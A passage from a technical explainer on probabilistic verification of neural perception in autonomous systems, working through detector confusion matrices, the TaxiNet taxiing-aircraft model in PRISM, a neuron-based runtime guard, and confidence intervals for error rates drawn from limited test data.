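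The higher figure may be too high for a lone pedestrian, because the label "there is a pedestrian" also covers groups, which give the detector several chances instead of one. An analyst could add a proposition for "exactly one pedestrian", but there would then be fewer frames for each label.

Splitting by distance changes the result in the three-frame example. Suppose the car takes one frame in each of three distance ranges, and the miss rates are 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01 as it gets closer. The true failure probability is 0.28 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000028, whereas using the average miss rate of 0.1 for every frame gives 0.001. When one detection is enough and the misses are independent, using the average never underestimates the failure probability, because the product of the miss rates is at most what we get by replacing each with their average. Averaging understated the risk in the earlier example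 because one unknown rate applied to all three frames.

Badithela and colleagues tested their matrices on a simulated car that approaches a crosswalk through a row of cells. The car must stop in the cell just before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting, must not stop there otherwise, and must never stop in an earlier cell. They write these rules in linear temporal logic, again with G for "always". In the 2023 paper, the rule for a waiting pedestrian amounts to

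G( pedestrian → ( in the cell before the crosswalk → speed = 0 ) ).

The 2022 version of this rule also forbids the car from being in any later cell while a pedestrian is waiting. Without that clause, a car that moves several cells in one time step could skip the stopping cell, drive through the crosswalk and still satisfy the formula. So people can make mistakes even when they write a rule about the whole system.

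To build the Markov chain, Badithela and colleagues add up the probabilities of all reports that would lead the controller to make a given move. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the car obeys all the rules. For a car with a maximum speed of one, this was only about 20 per cent. Splitting the matrices by distance roughly doubled the probability at low speeds, and using propositions instead of object classes also raised it. The detector was the same in all these cases, so the improvement came entirely from describing its errors differently. With randomly generated matrices in which the detector found more than 99 per cent of pedestrians, the probability was close to 1.

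The model assumes that the scene is static and that the car locates each detected object exactly. It also treats every frame separately, without the tracking that most real vehicles use to combine detections over time.

### From a probability to a proof

A model checker can compute the risk once the probabilities are known. We can also leave the probabilities as symbols and prove a general formula for the risk. *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (Ye, Woodcock and Foster, 2023) provides a programming language and proof rules for this.

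In this approach, a program is a relation between the state before it runs and the state afterwards. For example, the instruction x := x + 1 is the relation x′ = x + 1, where x′ is the new value of x. An ordinary relation either holds for a pair of states or doesn't. The Iverson bracket turns this into a number, so [x′ = x + 1] is 1 if the equation is true and 0 if it is false. A probabilistic program can also give a pair of states s and s′ a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a run starting in s ends in s′. The program that runs P with probability r and Q otherwise is the weighted sum r × P + (1 − r) × Q.

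To run P and then Q, we add up the probabilities of all the routes through an intermediate state v:

(P ; Q)(s, s′) = Σ_v P(s, v) × Q(v, s′).

In the braking example, let the variable d record whether the car has detected the obstacle, and let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the miss rates in the three frames. In frame i, d changes from false to true with probability 1 − mᵢ and stays false with probability mᵢ. Once true, it stays true. After two frames, there are two possible routes from false to false. The route through "false" has probability m₁ × m₂. The route through "true" has probability (1 − m₁) × 0, because the car doesn't forget a detection. The sum is m₁m₂, and a third frame makes it m₁m₂m₃. The statement "the car fails to brake with probability at most θ" has now become

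m₁m₂m₃ ≤ θ,

which holds or fails for any miss rates we care to insert. Engineers can also read it in the other direction, to find out which miss rates a given safety target θ allows.

The language applies Bayes' rule to evidence through an operation called parallel composition, written P ∥ L. This operation multiplies the probability of each final state by a weight L, which expresses how well that state fits the evidence, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

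Ye and colleagues illustrate it with a COVID-19 test. The variable c records whether a person has the disease and t records the test result. The program does the following:

1. Set c to true with probability p₁, and otherwise to false.
2. If c is true, set t to positive with probability p₂, and otherwise to negative.
3. If c is false, set t to positive with probability p₃, and otherwise to negative.
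4. Learn that t is positive.

After the first three steps, the sum over intermediate states gives four possible outcomes.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | p₁p₂ | p₁(1 − p₂) |
| No disease | (1 − p₁)p₃ | (1 − p₁)(1 − p₃) |

The evidence in the last step has the weight [t′ = positive], which is 1 in the left column and 0 in the right. Multiplying by it removes the negative results. What remains adds up to p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)p₃, and dividing by this total gives

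P( disease | positive ) = p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)p₃ ).

If the person takes a second test and it is also positive, we repeat the calculation with this result in place of p₁. The answer is

p₁p₂² / ( p₁p₂² + (1 − p₁)p₃² ).

The same program describes an obstacle detector if c means "there is an obstacle" and t is the detector's report. For detector A in the first table, p₁ = 0.01, p₂ = 0.9 and p₃ = 90/9,900. After one report of an obstacle, the probability that there is one is 0.5, so if a car brakes at the first report, there will be no obstacle half the times it brakes. After two reports, the probability is 0.99. This assumes that the two errors are independent, but a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

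The weights do not have to be 0 or 1. In another of their examples, a robot is in a circular room with doors at positions 0 and 2 and a blank wall at position 1. Its sensor is four times more likely to be right than wrong. If the robot is equally likely to be at any position and the sensor reports a door, the weights for the three positions are 4, 1 and 4, which give probabilities of 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. The robot then moves one place on, from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 0, and the sensor again reports a door. The movement shifts the probabilities to 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the second report multiplies them by 4, 1 and 4. After rescaling, the robot is at position 0 with probability 2/3, because only a robot that started at position 2 would have been at a door both times.

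Ye and colleagues use probabilistic choice for aleatoric uncertainty and parallel composition for epistemic uncertainty. Their method requires a starting probability for every possibility, even when there is no basis for choosing one. Badings and colleagues avoid this requirement by using intervals.

All the definitions and theorems are written in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks each step, and Ye and colleagues also verified their six examples in it. The check establishes that the formula follows from the program, but not that a detector's true p₂ is 0.9. Engineers still have to estimate p₂ from data.

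### Symbols or one fixed model

Proofs can also cover programs with no limit on the number of steps. Suppose the camera keeps taking frames until the network detects the obstacle, with the same miss rate m each time. We might guess that the first detection comes in frame n with probability mⁿ⁻¹(1 − m), and we can check this by considering one pass through the loop. The loop ends at frame 1 with probability 1 − m, which matches the formula. To end at a later frame n, the network must miss the obstacle in the first frame and then detect it after n − 1 more, which has probability m × mⁿ⁻²(1 − m) and also matches. Ye and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one formula can pass this check, so a guess that passes must give the loop's actual probabilities. It follows that for any m below 1, the network eventually detects the obstacle with probability 1, after 1/(1 − m) frames on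 average.

Probabilistic model checking usually starts from numerical probabilities. Ye and Woodcock (2024), in *RoboCertProb*, apply it to the probabilistic version of RoboChart, the graphical language for robot software that Attala also used. A probabilistic RoboChart design can contain junctions where the robot's next step is random. Ye and Woodcock define each design's meaning as a Markov chain or an MDP, and their tool translates the design into the input language of PRISM. The tool also translates the properties, which engineers write in a restricted form of English.

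Ye and Woodcock's running example is a robot that moves left or right along a line depending on a coin flip. The design does not specify the coin's bias, the greatest distance from the start or the maximum number of steps, so the engineer has to give each a value before PRISM can check anything. PRISM also assumes a closed world, in which nothing outside the model can affect the system, so the engineer has to describe any inputs from the environment too. They applied the method to the control software of a painting robot and of a farm robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light.

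With fixed numbers, checking every combination of 20 values for each of three miss rates takes 8,000 runs of the model checker, whereas the formula m₁m₂m₃ covers every combination. PRISM can also keep some transition probabilities symbolic, but the set of states still has to be finite and fixed in advance.

Model checking works better when the perception error model is large. A table with 100 true states and 100 possible estimates contains 10,000 probabilities, and a formula with that many symbols would be of little use. Model checking is also automatic, whereas somebody has to find the right formula for a loop before Isabelle can check it. The 2023 version of probabilistic unifying relations also can't express a choice without assigning probabilities to the options, so it can't represent an unpredictable pedestrian as an MDP can.

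### Perception still lacks a specification language

The probability that a component is correct can only be as precise as the definition of "correct". In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of a 2024 workshop with 30 participants, mostly academic researchers. They call for new specification languages because existing ones do not capture what it means for a perception component, or a complete computer vision system, to be correct. They suggest building on probabilistic and spatial logics and on scene graphs, which record the objects in a scene and the relations between them. Such a language should be able to express that a component works only with some probability, at least on data similar to its training data. To combine perception with planning and control, they recommend contracts, which state what each component assumes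 about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

The workshop took place two years before the report appeared, but two other publications from 2026 describe a similar gap. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* calls writing formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge and proposes a new logic for it. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* recommends research on specifications whose basic propositions carry probability distributions instead of being true or false. Some logics, such as Gaussian Distribution Temporal Logic, already express requirements on distributions. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* describes that logic as a way to plan a robot's movements when its perception is noisy.

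The missing language is not much of an obstacle for the taxiing aircraft, because the state-conditional form needs only a distance and an angle, but it matters more for a street scene. To count how often a detector finds a pedestrian, someone must first decide how far the box it draws may differ from the one a human drew and still count as a detection. That choice could determine whether a box around only a pedestrian's upper body counts, and whether the car meets its safety specification.

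## Replacing the network with measured error probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to a taxiing aircraft, working from test images to the probability that the whole system breaks a rule. Two numbers describe the aircraft's position, so counting the network's errors doesn't require first defining an object such as a pedestrian. The network, TaxiNet, is part of an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. From each image it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading, the angle between the aircraft and the line, in degrees. A controller uses the two estimates to steer.

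Boeing supplied two safety rules. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because it would then be off the taxiway, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would be hard to manoeuvre. Boeing also supplied 11,108 test images, each labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading. Unless it includes an optional guard, the analysis needs only TaxiNet's outputs for these images.

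### Fifteen states

The controller does not respond to small differences in position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the position into five bins, each 3.2 metres wide: far left, left, centre, right and far right. The centre bin covers positions within 1.6 metres of the line. The heading has three bins, with "straight" covering angles up to about 11.7 degrees on either side. This gives 15 safe states, plus error states for an aircraft that has broken a rule. TaxiNet's numerical estimates are sorted into the same bins, which turns the network into a classifier.

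Because estimates are scored by bin, some small errors count as wrong and some large ones count as correct. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres right of the line and TaxiNet puts it at 1.7 metres, the estimate counts as wrong because the two positions are in different bins. If TaxiNet puts it 1.5 metres left of the line, the estimate is off by 3 metres but counts as correct because both positions are in the same bin. The average error on the test images is 1.185 metres for position and 7.86 degrees for heading, so many estimates must fall in the wrong bin because the aircraft was near a border.

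Smaller bins would help, but every bin needs enough images to count errors in. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a learned image generator and divided the taxiing aircraft's starting positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells. That is 16,384 cells, more than the number of images Boeing supplied. A generator can produce new images for any cell, but a table of measured errors can't be filled in for cells without images.

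### Counting the errors

The confusion matrix for heading has one row for each true heading and one column for each estimated heading. Each percentage is a count divided by its row total.

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 (0%) | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
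| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

These percentages are the state-conditional probabilities p(s_est | s) from the previous section, estimated from data. A second table, with five rows and five columns, gives the corresponding probabilities for position. The two tables form TaxiNet's perception error model.

Because each count is divided by its row total, the test set does not need to contain the states in realistic proportions. If Boeing had collected twice as many images of aircraft heading right, the counts in the bottom row would roughly double and the percentages would stay about the same. The images within each row still have to be typical of what the camera sees in that state.

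TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly in 69.99 per cent of the images and the position correctly in 62.39 per cent. It appears excellent on heading when the aircraft is heading left and poor when it is heading right, and Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the position of the camera may be responsible. But the good result for left headings is partly due to TaxiNet predicting "left" too often. It predicted "left" for 4,360 images and was correct for only 2,010 of them.

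### Joining the tables to the aircraft

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) sets out the controller's rules, which fit in a small table. Far left counts as left here, and far right as right.

| Estimated position | Estimated heading left | Estimated heading straight | Estimated heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
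| Left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The model of the aircraft's movement is just as simple. A turn changes the heading by one bin. The aircraft then shifts sideways by one position in the direction of its new heading, or stays in its lane if it is now heading straight. If it is already heading right and turns right again, it breaks the heading rule. If it shifts beyond the outermost position, it leaves the taxiway.

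Before adding any perception errors, the researchers used a model checker to confirm that this controller never breaks either rule when its estimates are perfect. Every failure in the results below therefore starts with a wrong estimate.

As in the crosswalk model, the probability of moving from a state s to a state s′ in one control step is a sum over estimates:

P(s, s′) = Σ p(s_est | s), over every s_est whose action leads from s to s′.

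To keep the model simple, Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the errors in position and heading as independent, so p(s_est | s) is the product of one number from each table. PRISM accepts the parts separately, so they do not have to carry out the sum themselves. For an aircraft that is heading straight, one line of code sets the new heading estimate to straight, left or right with probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. Similar lines describe the rest of the tables, the controller and the movement. A counter makes PRISM go through them in order, so each control step is an estimate, then an action, then a movement. The result is a Markov chain, and the two safety rules become queries of the form P=? [ F error ], with a limit N on the number of steps. A limit is reasonable because the system only steers the aircraft from one waypoint to the next, and a separate planner chooses the waypoints.

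Nothing in the chain depends on how TaxiNet works inside. The two tables have 34 entries in total, and would have the same number for a network a thousand times larger, provided it estimated the same two quantities in the same bins. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps.

### Two control steps by hand

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, so the correct action is to go straight. The controller turns right instead if it receives the estimate "centre, heading left", or a position to the left of the line with any heading except right. Most of the risk comes from the first case, since TaxiNet classifies a straight heading as left in 30.4 per cent of images. In the model that Păsăreanu and colleagues published, these cases have a total probability of 0.2658.

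The aircraft is now in the right-hand position and heading right, so it should turn left. It breaks the heading rule if the controller turns right again. That takes two mistakes in the same image: TaxiNet has to place the aircraft in the centre, which happens about 34 per cent of the time, and read its heading as left, which happens 10.7 per cent of the time. The product is 0.0368. The probability of both wrong turns is

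0.2658 × 0.0368 = 0.0098.

The opposite sequence, two wrong turns to the left, adds only 0.000005 to the probability. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left as heading right. An aircraft starting in the ideal state therefore breaks the heading rule within two steps about once in a hundred attempts, nearly always by turning right.

The model exaggerates the effect of one bad image, so this result is less alarming than it would be if it came from a real aircraft. A single wrong command turns the modelled aircraft from a straight heading to one of at least 11.7 degrees and moves it into the next position. A real aircraft turns gradually and would probably receive many more images before it had turned that far.

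The same calculation shows which errors matter. TaxiNet's most common heading error, reading straight as left, is harmless if the next estimate is good enough for the controller to turn back. The second factor, 0.0368, is small because the controller keeps turning only if the estimate is very wrong. Halving either factor would halve the risk, so extra training on images of aircraft to the right of the line, which are rare in the test set, could reduce the risk as much as better performance on the line.

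### The same network on a coarser grid

*Assumption Generation* also contains a version of the model with three positions instead of five, built from the same 11,108 images. Its centre bin extends 2.7 metres to each side. The published tables let us calculate all the action probabilities in the two states from the example.

| True state | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, heading straight | 0.045 | 0.660 | 0.294 |
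| Right, heading right | 0.743 | 0.214 | 0.043 |

For example, the 0.294 is 0.962 × 0.304 for "centre, heading left", plus 0.002 × (0.675 + 0.304) for a position to the left with a heading of straight or left. The probability of two incorrect right turns is now 0.294 × 0.043, or about 0.0125, which is over a quarter higher than before, although the network and the images are the same.

The effect on the other safety rule is much larger. With three positions, "right" is next to the grass, so an aircraft there that is heading right leaves the taxiway if the controller goes straight, which happens with probability 0.214. Including the small contribution from the left side, the probability of leaving the taxiway within two steps is 0.064. With five positions, the aircraft cannot leave in two steps, because it moves at most one position per step and has two to cross before the edge.

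The probability of leaving the taxiway within two steps is either 6.4 per cent or zero, depending on the choice of bins. I would not quote either number as the risk of the Boeing system. Comparisons within one grid, such as between two versions of the network, are more reliable because both sides use the same crude model of the aircraft.

### Longer runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues published their results for longer runs as curves, for an aircraft that starts centred and heading straight. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) give numbers for a later model in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They used the same five positions but counted position and heading errors jointly, and treated a breach of either rule as an error. The probability of an error over 40 steps is 0.307 with all the images pooled, 0.030 with only bright images and 0.551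 with only dark ones.

These are worst cases over a range of starting conditions. The aircraft has to start centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, but it may start anywhere the rest of the time. From the ideal start in bright light, the error probability is only 0.009, according to Watson and colleagues. From the worst one, on the far right and heading right, it is 0.221. The reported figure is

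0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221 = 0.030.

Nearly three quarters of this number comes from the one start in ten that may be bad. An engineer who wants to reduce it might do better to check how the aircraft is lined up before handing over control than to retrain the network.

Watson and colleagues say that such probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt" because the models are high-level abstractions of real systems. They expect more accurate models to give lower values. That seems likely for the reasons above, but no comparison with a real aircraft, or even a detailed simulation, supports this expectation. In 2023 Păsăreanu and colleagues listed validation through simulation as future work.

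### A guard that reads the neurons

The analysis so far treats TaxiNet as a black box. But Boeing has the network's weights, and information from inside the network can make the system safer. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time guard that checks each image's effect on the network and rejects estimates that are likely to be wrong.

The guard is a set of rules that a tool called Prophecy extracts from the network. Prophecy runs the network on many images and records the values of its neurons. It then uses decision-tree learning to find combinations of values that correlate with errors, as Păsăreanu explains in the project slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. One rule for TaxiNet has eight conditions on neurons in two of its last layers. If all eight hold, the rule predicts that the position will be off by more than 1 metre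 or the heading by more than 5 degrees. The network computes these neuron values anyway, so checking them takes hardly any extra time.

These rules are patterns in data and carry no proof, unlike the robustness results that α,β-CROWN proves. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a guard could also use a robustness check on each image, if the check were fast enough. They could not use standard tools for TaxiNet, partly because it outputs numbers rather than classes and partly because they did not have its training data.

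When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another one. After M rejections in a row, it aborts and hands control to a fail-safe mechanism such as the pilot. The guard accepts 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1 per cent). The researchers computed new confusion matrices from the accepted images alone and used them in the same Markov chain.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position | 62.39% | 65.78% |
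| Correct heading | 69.99% | 76% |
| First wrong right turn | 0.2658 | 0.2370 |
| Second wrong right turn | 0.0368 | 0.0181 |
| Heading violation in two steps, turning right | 0.0098 | 0.0043 |

With the guard, accuracy improves by only a few percentage points, but the probability of two wrong right turns falls by more than half. Most of the benefit comes from the second turn, where the guard removes about half of the very wrong estimates that would keep the aircraft turning. Păsăreanu and colleagues also plot PRISM's results for longer runs, where the guard lowers the error probabilities for both rules.

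The guard is far from precise. Based on the accuracies in the table, TaxiNet had the right heading in about 42 per cent of the images the guard rejected, and the right position in about 47 per cent. Some of those rejections were still justified, because an estimate can be in the right bin and be off by more than 1 metre. Both limits in the rule are below TaxiNet's average errors on the test set.

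Rejecting good images does little harm if the camera can take another one. In the model, the aircraft stands still while the camera tries again, and every new image passes with the same probability of 0.821. The system aborts after M rejections in a row, so the chance of aborting at a given step is 0.179 to the power of M. With M = 3, the system would abort in about 16 per cent of 30-step runs. With M = 5, this drops to about 0.6 per cent, which is low enough to be practical. However, the calculation assumes that rejections are independent, and if the guard rejected the first image because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next four too. The model also uses one pass rate for all states. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that a separate rate for each state would be more precise. This would matter if the guard rejected more images near the edge of the taxiway, where an aborted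 run leaves the pilot less room.

The two kinds of verification can be used together. Building the guard requires access to the neurons, but once it is built, the analyst can treat the guard and the network as a single new black box, measure how often its estimates are wrong, and run the same analysis as before.

### What the numbers depend on

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images for each state are independent random samples of what the camera would see in that state, and that the distribution they come from does not change over time. A taxiway at an airport missing from the test set, or a rainier season, would violate the second assumption and make the tables wrong by an unknown amount.

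The Markov chain also treats the errors in successive images as independent once the true states are known, which is why we could multiply 0.2658 by 0.0368. If the first wrong turn happened because of poor light, the light will still be poor at the second, and the true probability could be higher than the product.

Treating position and heading errors as independent is a simplification that can be partly tested with the joint counts from Watson and colleagues. When the aircraft is centred and straight and TaxiNet gets the position right, it reads the heading as left in 665 of 2,172 images, or 30.6 per cent. The separate heading table gives 30.4 per cent, so the simplification works well there. It works much less well when the aircraft is one position to the left and heading straight. TaxiNet mistakenly places the aircraft in the centre in 1,056 of those images, and in 804 of the 1,056 (76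 per cent) it also reads the heading as left.

The two errors cancel out, because an aircraft to the left of the line should turn right, and the controller also turns right when it receives "centre, heading left". The separate tables would predict that the errors cancel in only 30 per cent of such images and that the controller usually goes straight, which fails to bring the aircraft back to the line. The simplified model is therefore too pessimistic in this state. It could be too optimistic in others, and the only way to find out is to count the errors jointly. That requires a table with 15 rows and 15 columns, which means estimating 225 entries instead of 34 from the same number of images.

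Using bins requires the usual assumption that error rates are constant within each interval, for example anywhere between 1.6 and 4.8 metres to one side of the line. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the state into bins can introduce inaccuracies, but say they assume it does not. They plan to develop versions for continuous states.

Păsăreanu and colleagues call their replacement for the network conservative because it maps each state to every possible estimate, but the safety computed with it can still be higher than the true system's. For example, the table gives a probability of zero to reading a left heading as right because that error never occurred in 2,101 images, but it could still occur in the next one. The researchers computed confidence intervals for the results, but only for runs of up to four steps, because that calculation was much slower.

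Even with perfect tables, the result would be an average over the images for each state. It can't rule out an image that leads to a crash, and it gives no protection against someone who paints a misleading line on the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues call it an "average-case" analysis, and the slides argue that a system should be safe at least in the average case. A bad result is therefore useful even when the exact probability is doubtful. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the probabilities, and by the time the paper appeared, the company was retraining TaxiNet because of what the confusion matrices had shown.

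## Allowing for limited test data

The Markov chain for the taxiing aircraft uses each measured error rate as if it were the true one. A different set of test images would have given slightly different rates, and a set on which the network happens to make unusually few errors can make an unsafe system look safe.

Suppose a regulator lets the three-frame braking car fail at most once in a thousand approaches, so the detector's miss rate can be at most 0.1. Suppose also that its true miss rate is 0.15, which gives a system risk of 0.15³, or 0.0034, more than three times the limit. An engineer tests the detector on 100 independent images of obstacles. On average it would miss 15, but there is about a 10 per cent chance that it misses 10 or fewer and the car wrongly passes. The model checker can't correct this mistake, because it computes the exact risk for whatever rates it is given. Testing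 on 1,000 images would reduce the chance of wrongly passing the car to less than one in 100,000.

### From counts to intervals

The analyst can allow for a test set that is unrepresentative by chance by giving the model a range of error rates instead of a single one. A standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the k errors observed in n independent images. For a 95 per cent interval, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of 2.5 per cent. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more errors would occur with that probability. If many teams each computed the interval from their own test set, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

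For 10 misses in 100 images, the interval runs from 0.049 to 0.176. Cubing both ends gives a system risk between 0.0001 and 0.0055. The regulator's limit of 0.001 lies inside that range, so 100 images are not enough to approve the car.

The method also works for errors that never occurred in the test, such as reading a left heading as right, which TaxiNet did in none of 2,101 images. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no such error would be

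(1 − p)²¹⁰¹,

which falls to 5 per cent at p = 0.0014. That is the upper limit at one-sided 95 per cent confidence, meaning that the whole 5 per cent goes to the upper end. A good shortcut for a count of zero is to divide 3 by the number of images.

In the two-step calculation, replacing the Markov chain's rate of zero with 0.0014 raises the probability that the aircraft breaks the heading rule by making two wrong left turns from 0.000005 to 0.00011, more than twenty times as high. The total risk of breaking the rule hardly changes, because two wrong right turns already contribute 0.0098. But if Boeing retrained the network and eliminated most of the wrong right turns, errors that nobody had seen could account for much of the remaining risk.

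### Choosing the worst probabilities

An interval MDP can represent these ranges. To find the highest possible risk, the model checker must choose the worst probabilities that fit in the intervals and add up to 1. Suppose a state has three possible successors, and the risk of eventually reaching an error from each is already known.

| Next state | Risk from there | Interval | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
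| Error | 1 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.03 |
| Near the edge | 0.2 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.17 |
| Centre | 0.01 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.80 |

The tool first gives every successor its lower limit, for a total of 0.91, and then gives the remaining 0.09 to the riskiest successors first. "Error" reaches its upper limit after receiving 0.02, so "near the edge" receives the other 0.07. The risk from the present state is then 0.03 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.072. Giving the 0.09 to the safest successors first produces the lowest possible risk, 0.039. The tool repeats this for every state until the values settle. If the model also contains choices without probabilities, the tool takes the worst of those as well.

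The bound from this procedure is valid but can be too pessimistic, because the procedure chooses the probabilities separately in each state. TaxiNet's heading table has one row for an aircraft heading straight, and the model uses that row in all five positions. An interval MDP can use a high rate of reading "straight" as "left" in one position and a low rate in another, although both rates come from the same row.

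A safety guarantee based on limited test data contains two probabilities. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calls a model statistically sound if it includes the true system's behaviour for at least a stated proportion of the test sets that might have been drawn. A typical guarantee would be that, with 95 per cent confidence in the test data, at least 99 per cent of journeys are safe. The 99 per cent allows for bad luck on a particular journey, and the 95 per cent allows for bad luck in the choice of test images, which would make the calculated risk wrong for every journey.

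### FACT and the errors that nobody saw

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a different tool, FACT, to compute confidence intervals for the taxiing aircraft's risk. FACT keeps each unknown rate the same wherever it occurs in the model, so it avoids the extra pessimism of the interval MDP. It first derives a formula for the system risk with the error rates as symbols, such as m³ for the braking car, where m is the miss rate. It then uses the counts from the confusion matrices to find a range for each rate, and searches those ranges for the formula's lowest and highest values.

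For TaxiNet, the formula contains 17 unknown rates and grows quickly with the length of the run. FACT could analyse at most four steps within a two-hour limit, whereas PRISM, using single rates, had analysed 30 almost instantly. FACT also had trouble with very small probabilities. The chance that the guarded system aborts within four steps is around one in a million, and the intervals for it should have widened at higher confidence levels but did not do so consistently. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software could not handle such small numbers. This limitation is worrying because a safe vehicle should have very small failure probabilities.

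Even for the four-step results, Păsăreanu and colleagues simplified the FACT analysis by leaving out the nine zeros among the 34 entries in TaxiNet's two tables. They acknowledge that each should have been treated as another unknown rate with a count of zero. When they included the zeros, they got results only for the heading rule in the version without the guard, for up to three steps. One comparison took 141 seconds with the zeros and 6 seconds without them. The intervals were almost the same either way, so they reported the faster results, which leave out the zeros.

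In the two-step calculation, the unseen heading error adds at most about 0.0001 to a risk of 0.0098, which explains why the intervals were so similar. But this is weak evidence about the other safety rule, on leaving the taxiway. The test set contains only 398 images of an aircraft on the far left, and TaxiNet did not place the aircraft to the right of the line in any of them. With so few images, the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.75 per cent at one-sided 95 per cent confidence. It is also one of the most dangerous errors possible, because the controller would probably respond by turning left, off the taxiway. For an aircraft on the far left and heading straight, allowing for the unseen error raises the modelled probability of a wrong left turn from 0.8 per cent to as much as 1.3 per cent.

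FACT's result is therefore a guarantee only if TaxiNet never makes any of the nine unseen errors. If it can make any of them, the true system is not among those that FACT analyzed, and the stated confidence does not apply. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using internal verification to prove that the errors can't happen. Such a proof would need a model of the camera and the scene.

### Error rates that change within a bin

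Collecting more images makes each interval narrower, but the interval still describes only the average rate in its bin. Suppose a detector finds 62 per cent of obstacles at 30 metres and 38 per cent at 40 metres. If the model has a single bin for that range, a large test will give a detection rate very close to 50 per cent. A car that takes its picture at 40 metres is less likely to detect the obstacle than the model assumes.

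*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both the limited data and the variation within bins. Its example is an emergency braking system whose detector reports either an obstacle or nothing. The method first divides the distance to the obstacle into bins, which can have equal widths or contain equal numbers of images. These bins don't have to match the ones in the model of the car's movement.

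For each bin, Cleaveland and colleagues compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate, because this type contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level. But in a model with 40 bins, as many as two ordinary 95 per cent intervals could be expected to miss the true rate. They therefore divide the permitted error among the bins. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole model, each of the 40 intervals must have an error level of 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The chance that at least one interval is wrong can't exceed the sum of the 40 error levels, which is 5 per cent, even if the mistakes in different bins are related.

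The price of this extra confidence is modest. For zero errors in 2,101 images, it raises the one-sided upper limit from 0.0014 to 0.0032.

To allow for variation within a bin, they fit a logistic curve to all the data. This is a smooth S-shaped curve LR(x) that gives an estimated detection rate at every distance x. The difference between its highest and lowest values in bin s is

δ_s = max LR(x) − min LR(x), for x in s.

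The final interval is [a − δ_s, b + δ_s], where [a, b] is the Clopper-Pearson interval for the bin. If the average rate lies between a and b, and the rate varies by no more than δ_s within the bin, then the rate at any point is within δ_s of the average and so lies inside the wider interval.

The bins should be neither too wide nor too narrow. Cleaveland and colleagues studied a synthetic detector whose detection rate at x metres is exactly 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))), which gives the 62 and 38 per cent in the example above. Suppose we have 1,000 images spread evenly between 30 and 40 metres, and we divide an error level of 5 per cent among the bins in this stretch. The table shows the result for a bin near 35 metres in which the detector found the obstacle in half the images.

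| Bin width | Images in the bin | Confidence interval | Widening at each end | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.245 | 0.22–0.78 |
| 1 m | 100 | 0.36–0.64 | 0.025 | 0.33–0.67 |
| 0.1 m | 10 | 0.07–0.93 | 0.0025 | 0.06–0.94 |

In the widest bin, almost all the uncertainty comes from the change in the detection rate between 30 and 40 metres, while in the narrowest it comes from having only ten images. Bins 1 metre wide give the tightest result, but with more data the best width would be smaller. Narrower bins also add states to the model, which makes it slower to check.

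### The theorem and its assumption

Cleaveland and colleagues combine the detector's intervals with a model of the controller and the car. The car could be anywhere within its present bin, so the model may allow several possible next bins and treats these as choices without probabilities. PRISM then computes the lowest and highest probabilities of staying safe, written P_min and P_max, over all those choices and all the detection rates in the intervals. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α,

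P_min ≤ true probability of staying safe ≤ P_max,

where α is the error level for the whole model. P_min is the important number for a safety case, because a model is conservative if its computed safety is never higher than the true system's safety.

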